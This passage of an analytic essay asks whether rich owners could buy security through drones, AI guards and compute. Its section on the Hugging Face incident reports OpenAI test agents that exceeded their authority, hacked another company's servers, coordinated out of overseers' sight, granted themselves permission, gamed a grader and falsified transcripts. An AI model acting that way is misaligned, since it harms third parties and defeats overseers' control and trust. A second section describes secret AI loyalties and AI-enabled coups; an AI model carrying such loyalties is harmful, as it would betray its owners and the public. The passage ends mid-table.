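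The advantage may already be moving back to the attacker. Russia has begun to send faster, jet-powered drones, and Ukraine stops only a little over half of them, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). The same article reports Zelenskyy's statement that captured documents show Russia planning to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and similar weapons. Stopping one costs from $2,000 to $4 million depending on the method, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026). But *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (Meduza, 2026) points out that the new drones lack the low price that made the old ones so useful. Each side keeps finding a cheaper way to counter what the other last bought, so a private owner who bought a drone defence once and then stopped paying for new ones would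 soon own an obsolete one.

Even an excellent defence lets some attacks through. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, in *Шахед*, cites defence ministry figures for May 2026, when Russia launched 8,150 drones and Ukraine shot down 7,476, or 92%. Some of the nearly 700 others were cheap decoys. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 for each target it hits with Shahed drones. That is the price of ten drones, so roughly nine are lost for each one that gets through. $350,000 is very little to spend on hitting a large data centre, which costs billions of dollars.

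Ballistic missiles are even harder to stop than attack drones. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* reports that Ukraine intercepted 10.2% of ballistic missiles in 2026, compared with more than 85% of attack drones in many periods. Private owners are unlikely to face ballistic missiles unless they quarrel with a government, but if they did, buying interceptor drones would not help much.

### Would AI make an advantage count for more?

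SIPRI puts Iran's 2025 military budget at $7.4 billion and that of the United States at $954 billion, a ratio of 129 to 1. At that ratio, the contest function with an m of 1 gives Iran less than a 1% chance of winning. Yet even with no prospect of defeating the United States, Iran used drones to kill six American service members in Kuwait, according to Fox News, and to damage airports, hotels and the Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

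Winning control of something and causing harm are therefore separate contests, and decisiveness can be high in one and low in the other. An owner cares about both because he wants to keep his property and avoid being killed.

AI seems likely to help attackers who only want to cause harm. Software that plans a route, recognises a face and steers a drone past jamming would let one angry person do what used to take a trained team. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists drone swarms and biological weapons among the dangerous technologies that advanced AI could bring sooner. An owner can spend a thousand times as much as such an attacker and still lose, because the owner has to protect his home, his family and every building he uses, while the attacker has to succeed only once. AI could also improve guarding, and constant camera surveillance may catch the attacker first. But a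 bodyguard's defence has to be nearly perfect to be worth buying, unlike defences in a war.

In a fight for territory or control of a government, AI might instead make the larger force more certain to win. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit best on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay fully effective. Constant surveillance by satellites and drones would bring real wars closer to those conditions by removing the hiding places that protect weaker sides. Machines also don't panic or desert, so a badly outnumbered side would have fewer lucky escapes.

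Mass production has a similar effect once defences start to run out. If a site has 100 interceptors that each reliably stop one drone, doubling an attack from 100 drones to 200 raises the number of hits from zero to 100. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes Russia doing something like this, often accepting the loss of more than 75% of its drones to wear down Ukraine's defences. If AI-run factories could build drones by the million, the side with the most factories would be the one able to overwhelm defences.

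Better technology could in theory let an owner beat a rival with a much larger budget, though only while his lead lasted and only if he had turned it into actual weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade. If so, a side one year ahead of its rival would have a lead that used to take ten years to build. If that lead made each of its machines as effective as three of the rival's, then with equal spending it would win 75% of the time at an m of 1 and 90% at an m of 2.

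The evidence suggests that cheap weapons make it easier to hurt the rich and that mass-produced weapons favour whoever can build the most, but I don't think it is strong enough to quantify either effect.

 For an owner, the second effect helps against weaker neighbours and works against him if his opponent is a large state.

### Fortunes, company budgets and armies

The largest fortunes are now close in size to the largest military budgets. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that Elon Musk's wealth passed $800 billion in early February 2026, and that the dozen richest Americans together had more than $2 trillion. Meta's 2025 revenue was larger than Russia's military budget, and its capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, was larger than France's military budget.

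| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| United States military spending, 2025 | 954 |
| Elon Musk's fortune, early 2026 | over 800 |
| China's military spending, 2025 | 336 |
| Meta's revenue, 2025 | 201 |
| Russia's military spending, 2025 | 190 |
| Meta's capital spending, 2025 | about 72 |
| France's military spending, 2025 | 68 |

This comparison overstates the owners' power, because an owner can spend a fortune only once, while a government raises its military budget again every year. If Musk could sell everything at full price, the proceeds would pay for about ten months of American military spending. But selling that many shares would lower their price, and the buyers would need courts to recognise their purchase. If he instead spent 5% of his fortune each year, he would have $40 billion a year, about the same as Spain's military budget. Against the American budget, he would have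 a 4% chance if m is 1 and a 0.2% chance if m is 2.

Governments can also spend far more than they do now. The United States spends 3.1% of national income on its military, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes a SIPRI researcher as saying that Congress has already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. If the United States spent 40% of national income, as Ukraine does, that would be about $12 trillion a year, or six times the combined fortunes of its dozen richest citizens. In Hirshleifer's model, a side that feels threatened moves resources into fighting, which suggests that potential spending is the right thing to compare.

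Company budgets are even less like military ones. Most of Meta's revenue is already committed to staff, electricity and suppliers. Its capital spending buys chips and buildings. The chips could be used to plan an attack or steer a drone, but they cannot physically stop an intruder. To turn computing power into force, an owner would need robots, explosives and factories, and people willing to sell them. The data centre is also a large, fixed target that stops working when its power or cooling fails.

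One year's budget also pays for only a small part of a country's military. SIPRI notes that in 2025 alone the United States put $13.9 billion into one class of attack submarine and $9.9 billion into a class of submarine that will carry nuclear missiles. These submarines add to the ships, aircraft, bases and trained crews that the country has built up over decades. A new private force would start with none of these and would have to survive the years it took to catch up.

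A fortune could buy much more relative military power in poor countries. SIPRI puts military spending in 2025 at $2.1 billion in Nigeria, $1.2 billion in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $199 million in Somalia. An owner with $40 billion a year could spend 200 times as much as Somalia does on its military, and might well defeat its army if he could get the weapons. But almost all of his wealth would still be elsewhere, where governments with far larger armies could seize it.

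## Would automated guards obey the people who pay for them?

A private force that could defeat Somalia's army could also rob or replace the man who paid for it. Rulers have faced this problem for as long as they have had armies, and political scientists call it the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that an able mercenary captain will seek his own greatness, even at his employer's expense, and that an incompetent one will lose. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

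### When a strong guard stays loyal

McMahon and Slantchev model the dilemma as a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler decides how strong to make the general's force, and the general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. If the ruler stays in power, he still has to defeat an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion. The coup and the fight against the outside threat both follow the ratio version of the contest function, with a decisiveness of 1.

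Four numbers settle what the general does. S is the strength of his force, on a scale where the ruler's own defences count as 1, and T is the strength of the outside threat on the same scale. The general's benefit from the existing order is b, as a share of what he would get from ruling, and c is what a coup attempt costs him. His two options are worth:

Loyalty: b × S/(S + T)

Coup: S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

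Suppose S is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. If the outside threat is weak, at 2, loyalty is worth 0.33 to the general and a coup is worth 0.43, so he rebels. If the threat is strong, at 12, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. His choice switches at a threat of 8. A coup hurts him immediately, but he benefits from the prize only if he then survives the outside threat, so a stronger threat makes rebellion less attractive.

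The ruler can also buy loyalty or limit the force. In this example, raising b to 0.7 or cutting S to 1.5 keeps the general loyal however small the threat is. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup, although sometimes only by leaving the army too weak to do its job. They also find that a ruler who fears a coup should hire the ablest general and give him fewer weapons, not appoint an incompetent one as is commonly thought. This result depends on their assumption that weapons cost money but ability is free.

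The ruler faces the dilemma again when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she expects a large threat and arms him to meet it, she may face a coup if the threat turns out to be small. If she arms him only for a small threat, he stays loyal but may lose to a large one. A rich client is usually in the ruler's position because he relies on his security company to tell him how much danger he is in.

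Guards can also betray an employer by failing to defend him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to defend the ruler against a rebellion. A bodyguard who could easily find work with the next owner likewise has little reason to defend the current one.

### Wagner's mutiny and the billionaires' bunkers

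Russia's Wagner Group shows that a paid force can quickly turn against the state that pays it. Wagner had fought for Russia in Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in the year to May 2023. That June, the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended their leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's control over them. He began a mutiny on 23 June. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. It turned back about 200 kilometres from the capital after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

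Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the defence ministry, not Putin, so this may not have been an attempted coup. But the model explains the timing fairly well. The ministry's order gave Prigozhin much less to gain from staying loyal, and his men had recently left the front after capturing the city of Bakhmut, so they were no longer fighting the enemy Russia paid them to fight. Few regular units tried to stop the column, which is the kind of disloyalty Paine describes.

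Putin survived with the help of a foreign ally, and he still had the rest of his army and his security services. A private owner in a collapsed state would have nothing comparable. The writer Douglas Rushkoff says five very wealthy men paid him to talk about the future of technology but mostly wanted to discuss how to survive a catastrophe. *Survival of the Richest*, Leggett's commentary on Rushkoff's essay of the same name, quotes one of them asking how to "maintain authority over my security force" after the collapse. The men wondered how they would pay guards once money was worthless. According to Rushkoff, they considered food stores with locks that only they could open, collars to discipline the guards, and robots to replace them. He advised the men to start treating their guards well now.

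Rushkoff does not name the men, so we have only his word for the story, but they understood their problem correctly. After a collapse, an owner has less to offer his guards, and no police force will punish them for robbing him. If b in the earlier example falls to 0.2 and c to 0.05, the general stays loyal only against a threat of 44 or more, which is eleven times his own strength and which he has a one in twelve chance of surviving. The owner's guards would therefore stay loyal only when the threat was so strong that they would almost certainly fail to protect him.

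Rulers have often protected themselves by setting one armed force against another. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, although the political scientist Erica De Bruin warns of possible downsides in Duck of Minerva's interview *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*. An owner could similarly hire two rival security companies, but he would have to feed twice as many armed people, and the two companies might fight each other or agree to split his property between them.

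### Soldiers loyal to one person

Robots appealed to Rushkoff's hosts because a machine might have no ambitions of its own. In the model, such a machine would not weigh loyalty against a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would make this kind of obedience possible, and that this is a serious danger to everyone else. It describes three ways AI could help a single person or a small group seize a state, if the AI outperformed top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

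Singular loyalty means that a whole workforce of AI systems obeys one person or a small group. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A head of state could replace them with machines and press for military systems that put the ruler's commands above the law. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about adopting fully autonomous weapons but think competition between countries could make them move faster. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work. After a coup, the ruler could even replace the people who had supported it.

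An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been built to covertly serve someone other than its apparent owner. Military robots with a secret loyalty could pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Davidson and colleagues compare such systems to human spies, but add that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire workforce. They think the greatest danger comes from the leaders of AI companies and projects. A chief executive whose staff were already obedient AI systems could order them to build secret loyalty into the next generation without any other person knowing.

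The third way is exclusive access. A few people inside an AI company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain enough power to stage a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself.

Davidson and colleagues write about threats to governments, but their argument also applies to private owners. The head of an AI company who trained his own robot guards might make them loyal only to him, a loyalty no ruler in history has had. Somebody who made a fortune in property would have to buy his guards from such a company, and they might be loyal only to their manufacturer.

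### Who else could give the orders?

An automated guard without ambitions would still obey someone, and the buyer has to make sure that nobody else can take control of it. The developer has the first opportunity to do so, because it trains the system. A secret loyalty to the developer might stay hidden for years and affect the guard's behavior only once, when the developer and the buyer fell out.

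Software updates are a second way for an owner to lose control of his guards. A guard that obeyed its owner on delivery can change its behaviour overnight if the supplier, or a thief with the supplier's passwords, sends it new instructions. The owner could refuse all updates, but his guards would then keep every weakness attackers had discovered since he bought them. The supplier could also stop serving a customer it no longer wanted.

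If automated guards obeyed perfectly, a kidnapper who forced their owner to give an order, or who convincingly imitated his voice, could command every machine on the estate. A human bodyguard who sees a gun at his employer's head knows not to follow the employer's instructions. Engineers could train machines to refuse in such cases, but the owner would then have to trust the machines' judgment about when to disobey.

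Robots that run the same model share its faults. If each of 100 human guards has a 5% chance of joining a plot, they decide independently, and the plot needs 50 of them, it will almost never succeed. If 100 robots run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model contains a secret loyalty, there is a 5% chance that all 100 turn on their owner at once. Real human guards do not decide independently, as Wagner's thousands of fighters showed when they followed one man. But a human plotter has to recruit people, and any of them may warn the victim.

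Even an honest developer with secure updates might sell a guard that does something nobody ordered. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, and current systems are sometimes not aligned.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that worked through a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. It told each agent to exploit only one specified weakness. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, except for access to a controlled service for installing software.

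METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR evaluates AI systems, and it worked with Redwood Research, another research organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that no human had authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

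Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. By 19 July they had also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR found that the agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board at the time joined anyway. A few agents acted as coordinators and sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own test to gather information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission,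 then posted permission to proceed with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed activity on an earlier message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff who investigated an alert advised that there was no need to stop the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI asked the next day whether the attack had affected its own data there. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

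This delay matters because the guardianship dilemma is worst when the guard knows more than the ruler. OpenAI built these systems and employs many of the people best able to understand them, yet for a week it did not know that they had attacked another company. A private buyer would probably know even less about what his guards were doing.

### What remains disputed

The accounts differ on why the agents carried out the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as just completing a task and looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's August summary still gives the search for solutions online as a main reason. METR concluded that the agents had found a way to produce the answers days earlier and were mainly trying to learn how the test would check those answers, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check,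 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The cause of this behaviour is less certain. OpenAI blames several things, including test problems that may have had no solution and training that rewarded complicated forms of cheating. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outsiders could investigate such causes thoroughly only with deep access, including the ability to run every model involved. METR could not run the main model in this case. OpenAI also set the scope of METR's inquiry and could remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it states otherwise.

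The records are not fully reliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries that agents had created, though the ones it found were small and obvious tests. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model's account was misleading. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. The false entries should still worry an owner who checks on his guards by reading their activity logs.

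It is also unclear how often a commercial product would behave this way. The test ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public systems. OpenAI says that the ordinary ChatGPT setup made its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in a later test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. Both figures are OpenAI's own, because METR's inquiry did not cover how well the safeguards work.

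The incident is therefore good evidence that some current systems exceed their authority under pressure, but weak evidence about how robot guards would treat their owner, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take OpenAI's place. They behaved less like Prigozhin than like an overzealous guard who breaks into the neighbour's house to make sure his employer is safe. That sort of guard could still ruin an owner, especially if the neighbour was a government. The conditions that led to the attack would also be common in security work, where many copies of a system might spend days exchanging messages and working on a task that cannot be completed perfectly.

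### When machines would be safer than people

In a working state, employers are already fairly safe from their human guards, because a guard who robs his employer faces the police. Machines improve on human guards most clearly in narrow jobs. A camera can't join a plot, and an interceptor that can fire only at drones would be of little use in a coup. Limiting what a guard can do is also how McMahon and Slantchev's ruler deals with a dangerous general, and it has the same drawback here, since a machine too limited to threaten its owner may also be too limited to stop a serious attack.

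A general-purpose robot force would be safer than a human one only if several conditions all held. The owner, or experts he had good reason to trust, would have to be able to check how the system was trained and whom it obeys. The system would have to be impossible to change without the owner's consent. A separate monitor would have to notice misconduct and stop the machines quickly, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack within hours. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but an armed robot could do a lot of harm in that time.

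An owner who bought guards from two independent developers would be much less likely to lose his whole force at once, but more likely to have some disloyal guards. If each system has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that both have one is 0.25%, while the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. Splitting the force makes sense only if the loyal half could defeat the other half, and if the two could not reach an agreement of their own, as agents with different tasks did on OpenAI's network.

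If engineers learned to verify alignment and rule out secret loyalties, a robot guard could be much safer for its owner than any human guard, because nobody could bribe it and it would not act for its own gain. The heads of AI companies and governments might be able to confirm this first, because they can inspect the training or demand that someone else inspect it. A rich buyer would depend on their honesty and on courts that could punish them if they betrayed the buyer.

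Rushkoff's hosts wanted robots for a world without courts, where they could not hire new engineers or replace a supplier they no longer trusted. Human guards would be dangerous there too, but an owner could at least give them a reason to keep him alive, for instance by housing their families and sharing his food and authority. Unless the hosts could verify their robots before the collapse and maintain them without outside help afterwards, they would probably do better to take Rushkoff's advice.

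## Who controls the chips, models and weapons that money would have to buy?

Even if robot guards obeyed their owner perfectly, the owner would still have to get them from someone. Money buys defence only if someone is willing to sell it, the seller's government allows the sale, and neither can undo it later. A few companies in a few countries make these decisions for most of what an automated force needs. The shares in the table are estimates for 2024 or 2025, and the drone figure is the roughest.

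| What the owner needs | Main suppliers | Who could block the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | The Dutch and American governments |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue and some 90% of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan, the United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, with over half of the world's AI compute, then Google | The United States |
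| Data centres and power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The companies, power utilities, local authorities |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The companies, the United States |
| Small drones | DJI (China), with 70% or more of commercial sales | China, or the buyer's own government |
| Humanoid robots | AgiBot, Unitree, UBTech (all China) | China |
| Battery cells | CATL and BYD lead a Chinese industry with about 80% of production | China |
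| Rare-earth magnets for motors | China, with over 90% | China |
| Missiles and explosives | Licensed arms makers | The maker's government |

### From ASML to Nvidia

Making the most advanced chips requires a machine that only ASML can build. It fires a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second to produce ultraviolet light of a very short wavelength, then uses the light to print circuits on silicon. Each machine costs at least about $200 million. ASML gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. TSMC uses the machines to make chips that Nvidia, Google and others design, and mounts each processor next to stacks of fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large quantities.

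A fortune of $100 billion could pay for several chip factories, but not for the experience needed to run them. Intel and Samsung have spent similar sums and still trail TSMC. Buying finished chips is much easier. An American could probably buy 3,000 Nvidia chips today for about $100 million, with little scrutiny.

Anyone placing a larger order has to compete with the biggest technology companies. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024. Nvidia could refuse a private buyer without losing much revenue, which it could not do with Microsoft.

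### Export controls

Governments can also stop sales that a company wants to make. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC has to comply. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

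Money did little to protect Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, from such a rule in 2020. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and had revenue of more than $130 billion a year. TSMC stopped supplying it that September, and its revenue fell by almost 30% the next year, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. In 2023 it released a phone with a fairly advanced chip from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. That recovery took three years, and Huawei had help from the Chinese government, which was spending tens of billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry. A private owner whom the US government cut off would not have that kind of government support.

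Some chips get past the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The rules also change with politics. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. A rich buyer might find a smuggler or lobby for an exception, but couldn't rely on either in an emergency.

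Sellers may keep some control after delivery. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, but a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location.

### Drones, robots and explosives

China makes most of the parts for the machines that the chips would control. In October 2024, the Chinese government sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Its only battery supplier was in China, so Skydio had to ration customers to one battery per drone for months while it looked for another supplier.

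In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran out of magnets. The United States then stopped sales of chip-design software to China, and by the summer the two governments had agreed to ease both restrictions. They could make that deal because each had something the other needed, whereas a private buyer can usually withhold only money, which a government can do without.

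A buyer's own government can also limit what he can buy. In December 2025, American regulators blocked approval of new foreign-made drone models. The cheapest and best small drones are foreign-made, so buyers can get only older models of them.

Robots are not yet useful guards. The market research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Few of them could do a full day's work in a warehouse. In 2022, six robot companies, including Unitree and the American company Boston Dynamics, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. A buyer could still attach a gun, but the maker could then refuse to provide repairs and software.

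Missiles and explosives are the hardest to buy, because arms makers need licences and sell mainly to governments, which already struggle to get enough. The American military has long relied on a single plant in Tennessee for one of its main explosives and on foreign suppliers for TNT. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. Even if Washington let a private buyer order such weapons, he would have to wait behind armies.

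### Who owns the compute

Private companies already own much of the computing power used for AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 large AI computing systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025). Companies' share of the systems' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are approximate because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total AI supercomputer performance.

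Epoch AI, which counts chips instead of whole systems, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. Google therefore depends much less on Nvidia than its rivals do, though it still needs outside factories to make its chips.

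The largest sites are growing quickly. The biggest system in Pilz and colleagues' data was Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and now owns both data centres.

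The companies that build the best models often don't own the chips those models run on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for a reported $1.25 billion a month, and even Google reportedly pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*.

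These contracts can be ended at short notice. Reflection AI, a start-up that plans to release open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. According to the news site OODA Loop, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. xAI says it built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days. Even at that remarkable speed, a tenant who started building a replacement on receiving notice would be without computers for about a month.

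Very few individuals control any of this compute. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Almost everyone else who has grown rich from AI shares cannot direct how any of the chips are used. Even Zuckerberg could not lawfully use Meta's data centres to run a private army. Other shareholders could sue him, and he would depend on employees to do the work.

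### Starlink in Ukraine

Unlike most owners, Musk has a service that an army can't replace. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, connects Ukraine's drones, artillery and command posts. A Головне в Україні summary of reporting by The Atlantic, *Ілон Маск отримав надзвичайний вплив на війну в Україні через Starlink*, quotes an estimate of more than 250,000 terminals in the war zone. Musk or his company has repeatedly decided where these terminals work, although the people involved disagree about some of the most important decisions.

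Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that in 2022 Musk secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage in Russian-occupied Crimea, which stranded Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk denied this and said he had only refused an emergency request to turn coverage on. Isaacson then acknowledged his mistake (Hetzner 2023, *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*).

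In July 2025, Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter who said that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in the Kherson region in autumn 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the area. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) describes surveillance drones going dark. According to ARISE News, employees switched off at least 100 terminals, and a Ukrainian official said that the army's attempt to surround a Russian position failed as a result. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not identify any error. Isaacson's correction doesn't settle this dispute, because it was about a different event.

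In February 2026, SpaceX used the same power in Ukraine's favour. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been using thousands of Starlink terminals on the battlefield. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) reported that on 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, which damaged Russian units' communications. A Ukrainian official called the cut-off a disaster for Moscow, although Reuters' *Starlink used by Russian forces deactivated on battlefield, Ukraine says* (2026) could not determine its scale.

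In October, Ukrainian drone operators also began to lose contact with aircraft that used Starshield, the network's military-grade service. They later learned that the terminals had begun to stop working above 160 kilometres an hour, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article based on Ukrainian reporting. SpaceX had given no warning, and some units lost drones worth millions of dollars. Service returned to normal after about a week. In November, President Zelenskyy said the restrictions were back and were making it harder to intercept Russian drones, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026).

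Musk said that Starlink had never permitted offensive drone strikes over its civilian service, and that SpaceX had closed a loophole. This explanation does not fit the complaints very well, since Starshield is a military service and some of the affected drones were defensive interceptors. The trouble also began just after relations between Trump and Ukraine worsened. The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026) described the cause as unclear, and nobody outside SpaceX and the American government seems to know whether Musk acted alone.

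Even with its large military budget, Ukraine could not buy a replacement for SpaceX's satellite network. A consultant told The Straits Times that the main European network was poorly suited to the front line and that switching would mean replacing thousands of terminals. Averre (2026) writes in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that a tank or a shell, unlike a satellite connection, keeps working whatever its maker thinks. Ukraine has used a SpaceX rocket to launch the first satellite of its own planned network.

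Private owners who sell a technology are in a different position from those who have to buy it. Musk could hamper a national army for a week while losing almost nothing himself, but this power also made him a target. According to Hetzner, Musk suggested early in the war that Putin might try to have him assassinated, and after the Crimea story some people called for the American government to nationalise Starlink. SpaceX needs that government's permission to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, so the United States has a hold over Musk much like the one he has over Ukraine.

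### OpenAI and Cursor

Musk was the buyer in a similar dispute in 2026. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular tool for writing code with AI models from several companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking an earlier contract after Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

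OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. So SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor without getting a secure right to the technology inside Cursor's product. An owner who bought a security firm for its AI guards could have the same problem if the guards ran on someone else's model.

Losing OpenAI's models hurt Cursor less than it might seem. Its co-founder said they handled only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*), though he had good reason to play down the loss. Developers could also have paid OpenAI directly and kept using its models in the editor.

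OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that gives the tool, now called Grok Build, access to OpenAI's most capable models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

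OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling its shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. If so, Musk recovered his access because he had something to trade. A property billionaire in the same position could offer only money, and would have about eleven weeks to find another supplier, which is enough time in an ordinary year but not during a siege.

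### What each kind of owner keeps

People who are rich from AI may own shares in an AI company, rent its models, or physically control the machines, and each position has a different weakness.

| What the owner has | If a supplier turns hostile | If the host state turns hostile | If an attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI company | Keeps the shares, but they never gave him a right to use the models | Can lose everything to a freeze or seizure | Keeps the shares, though their price may fall |
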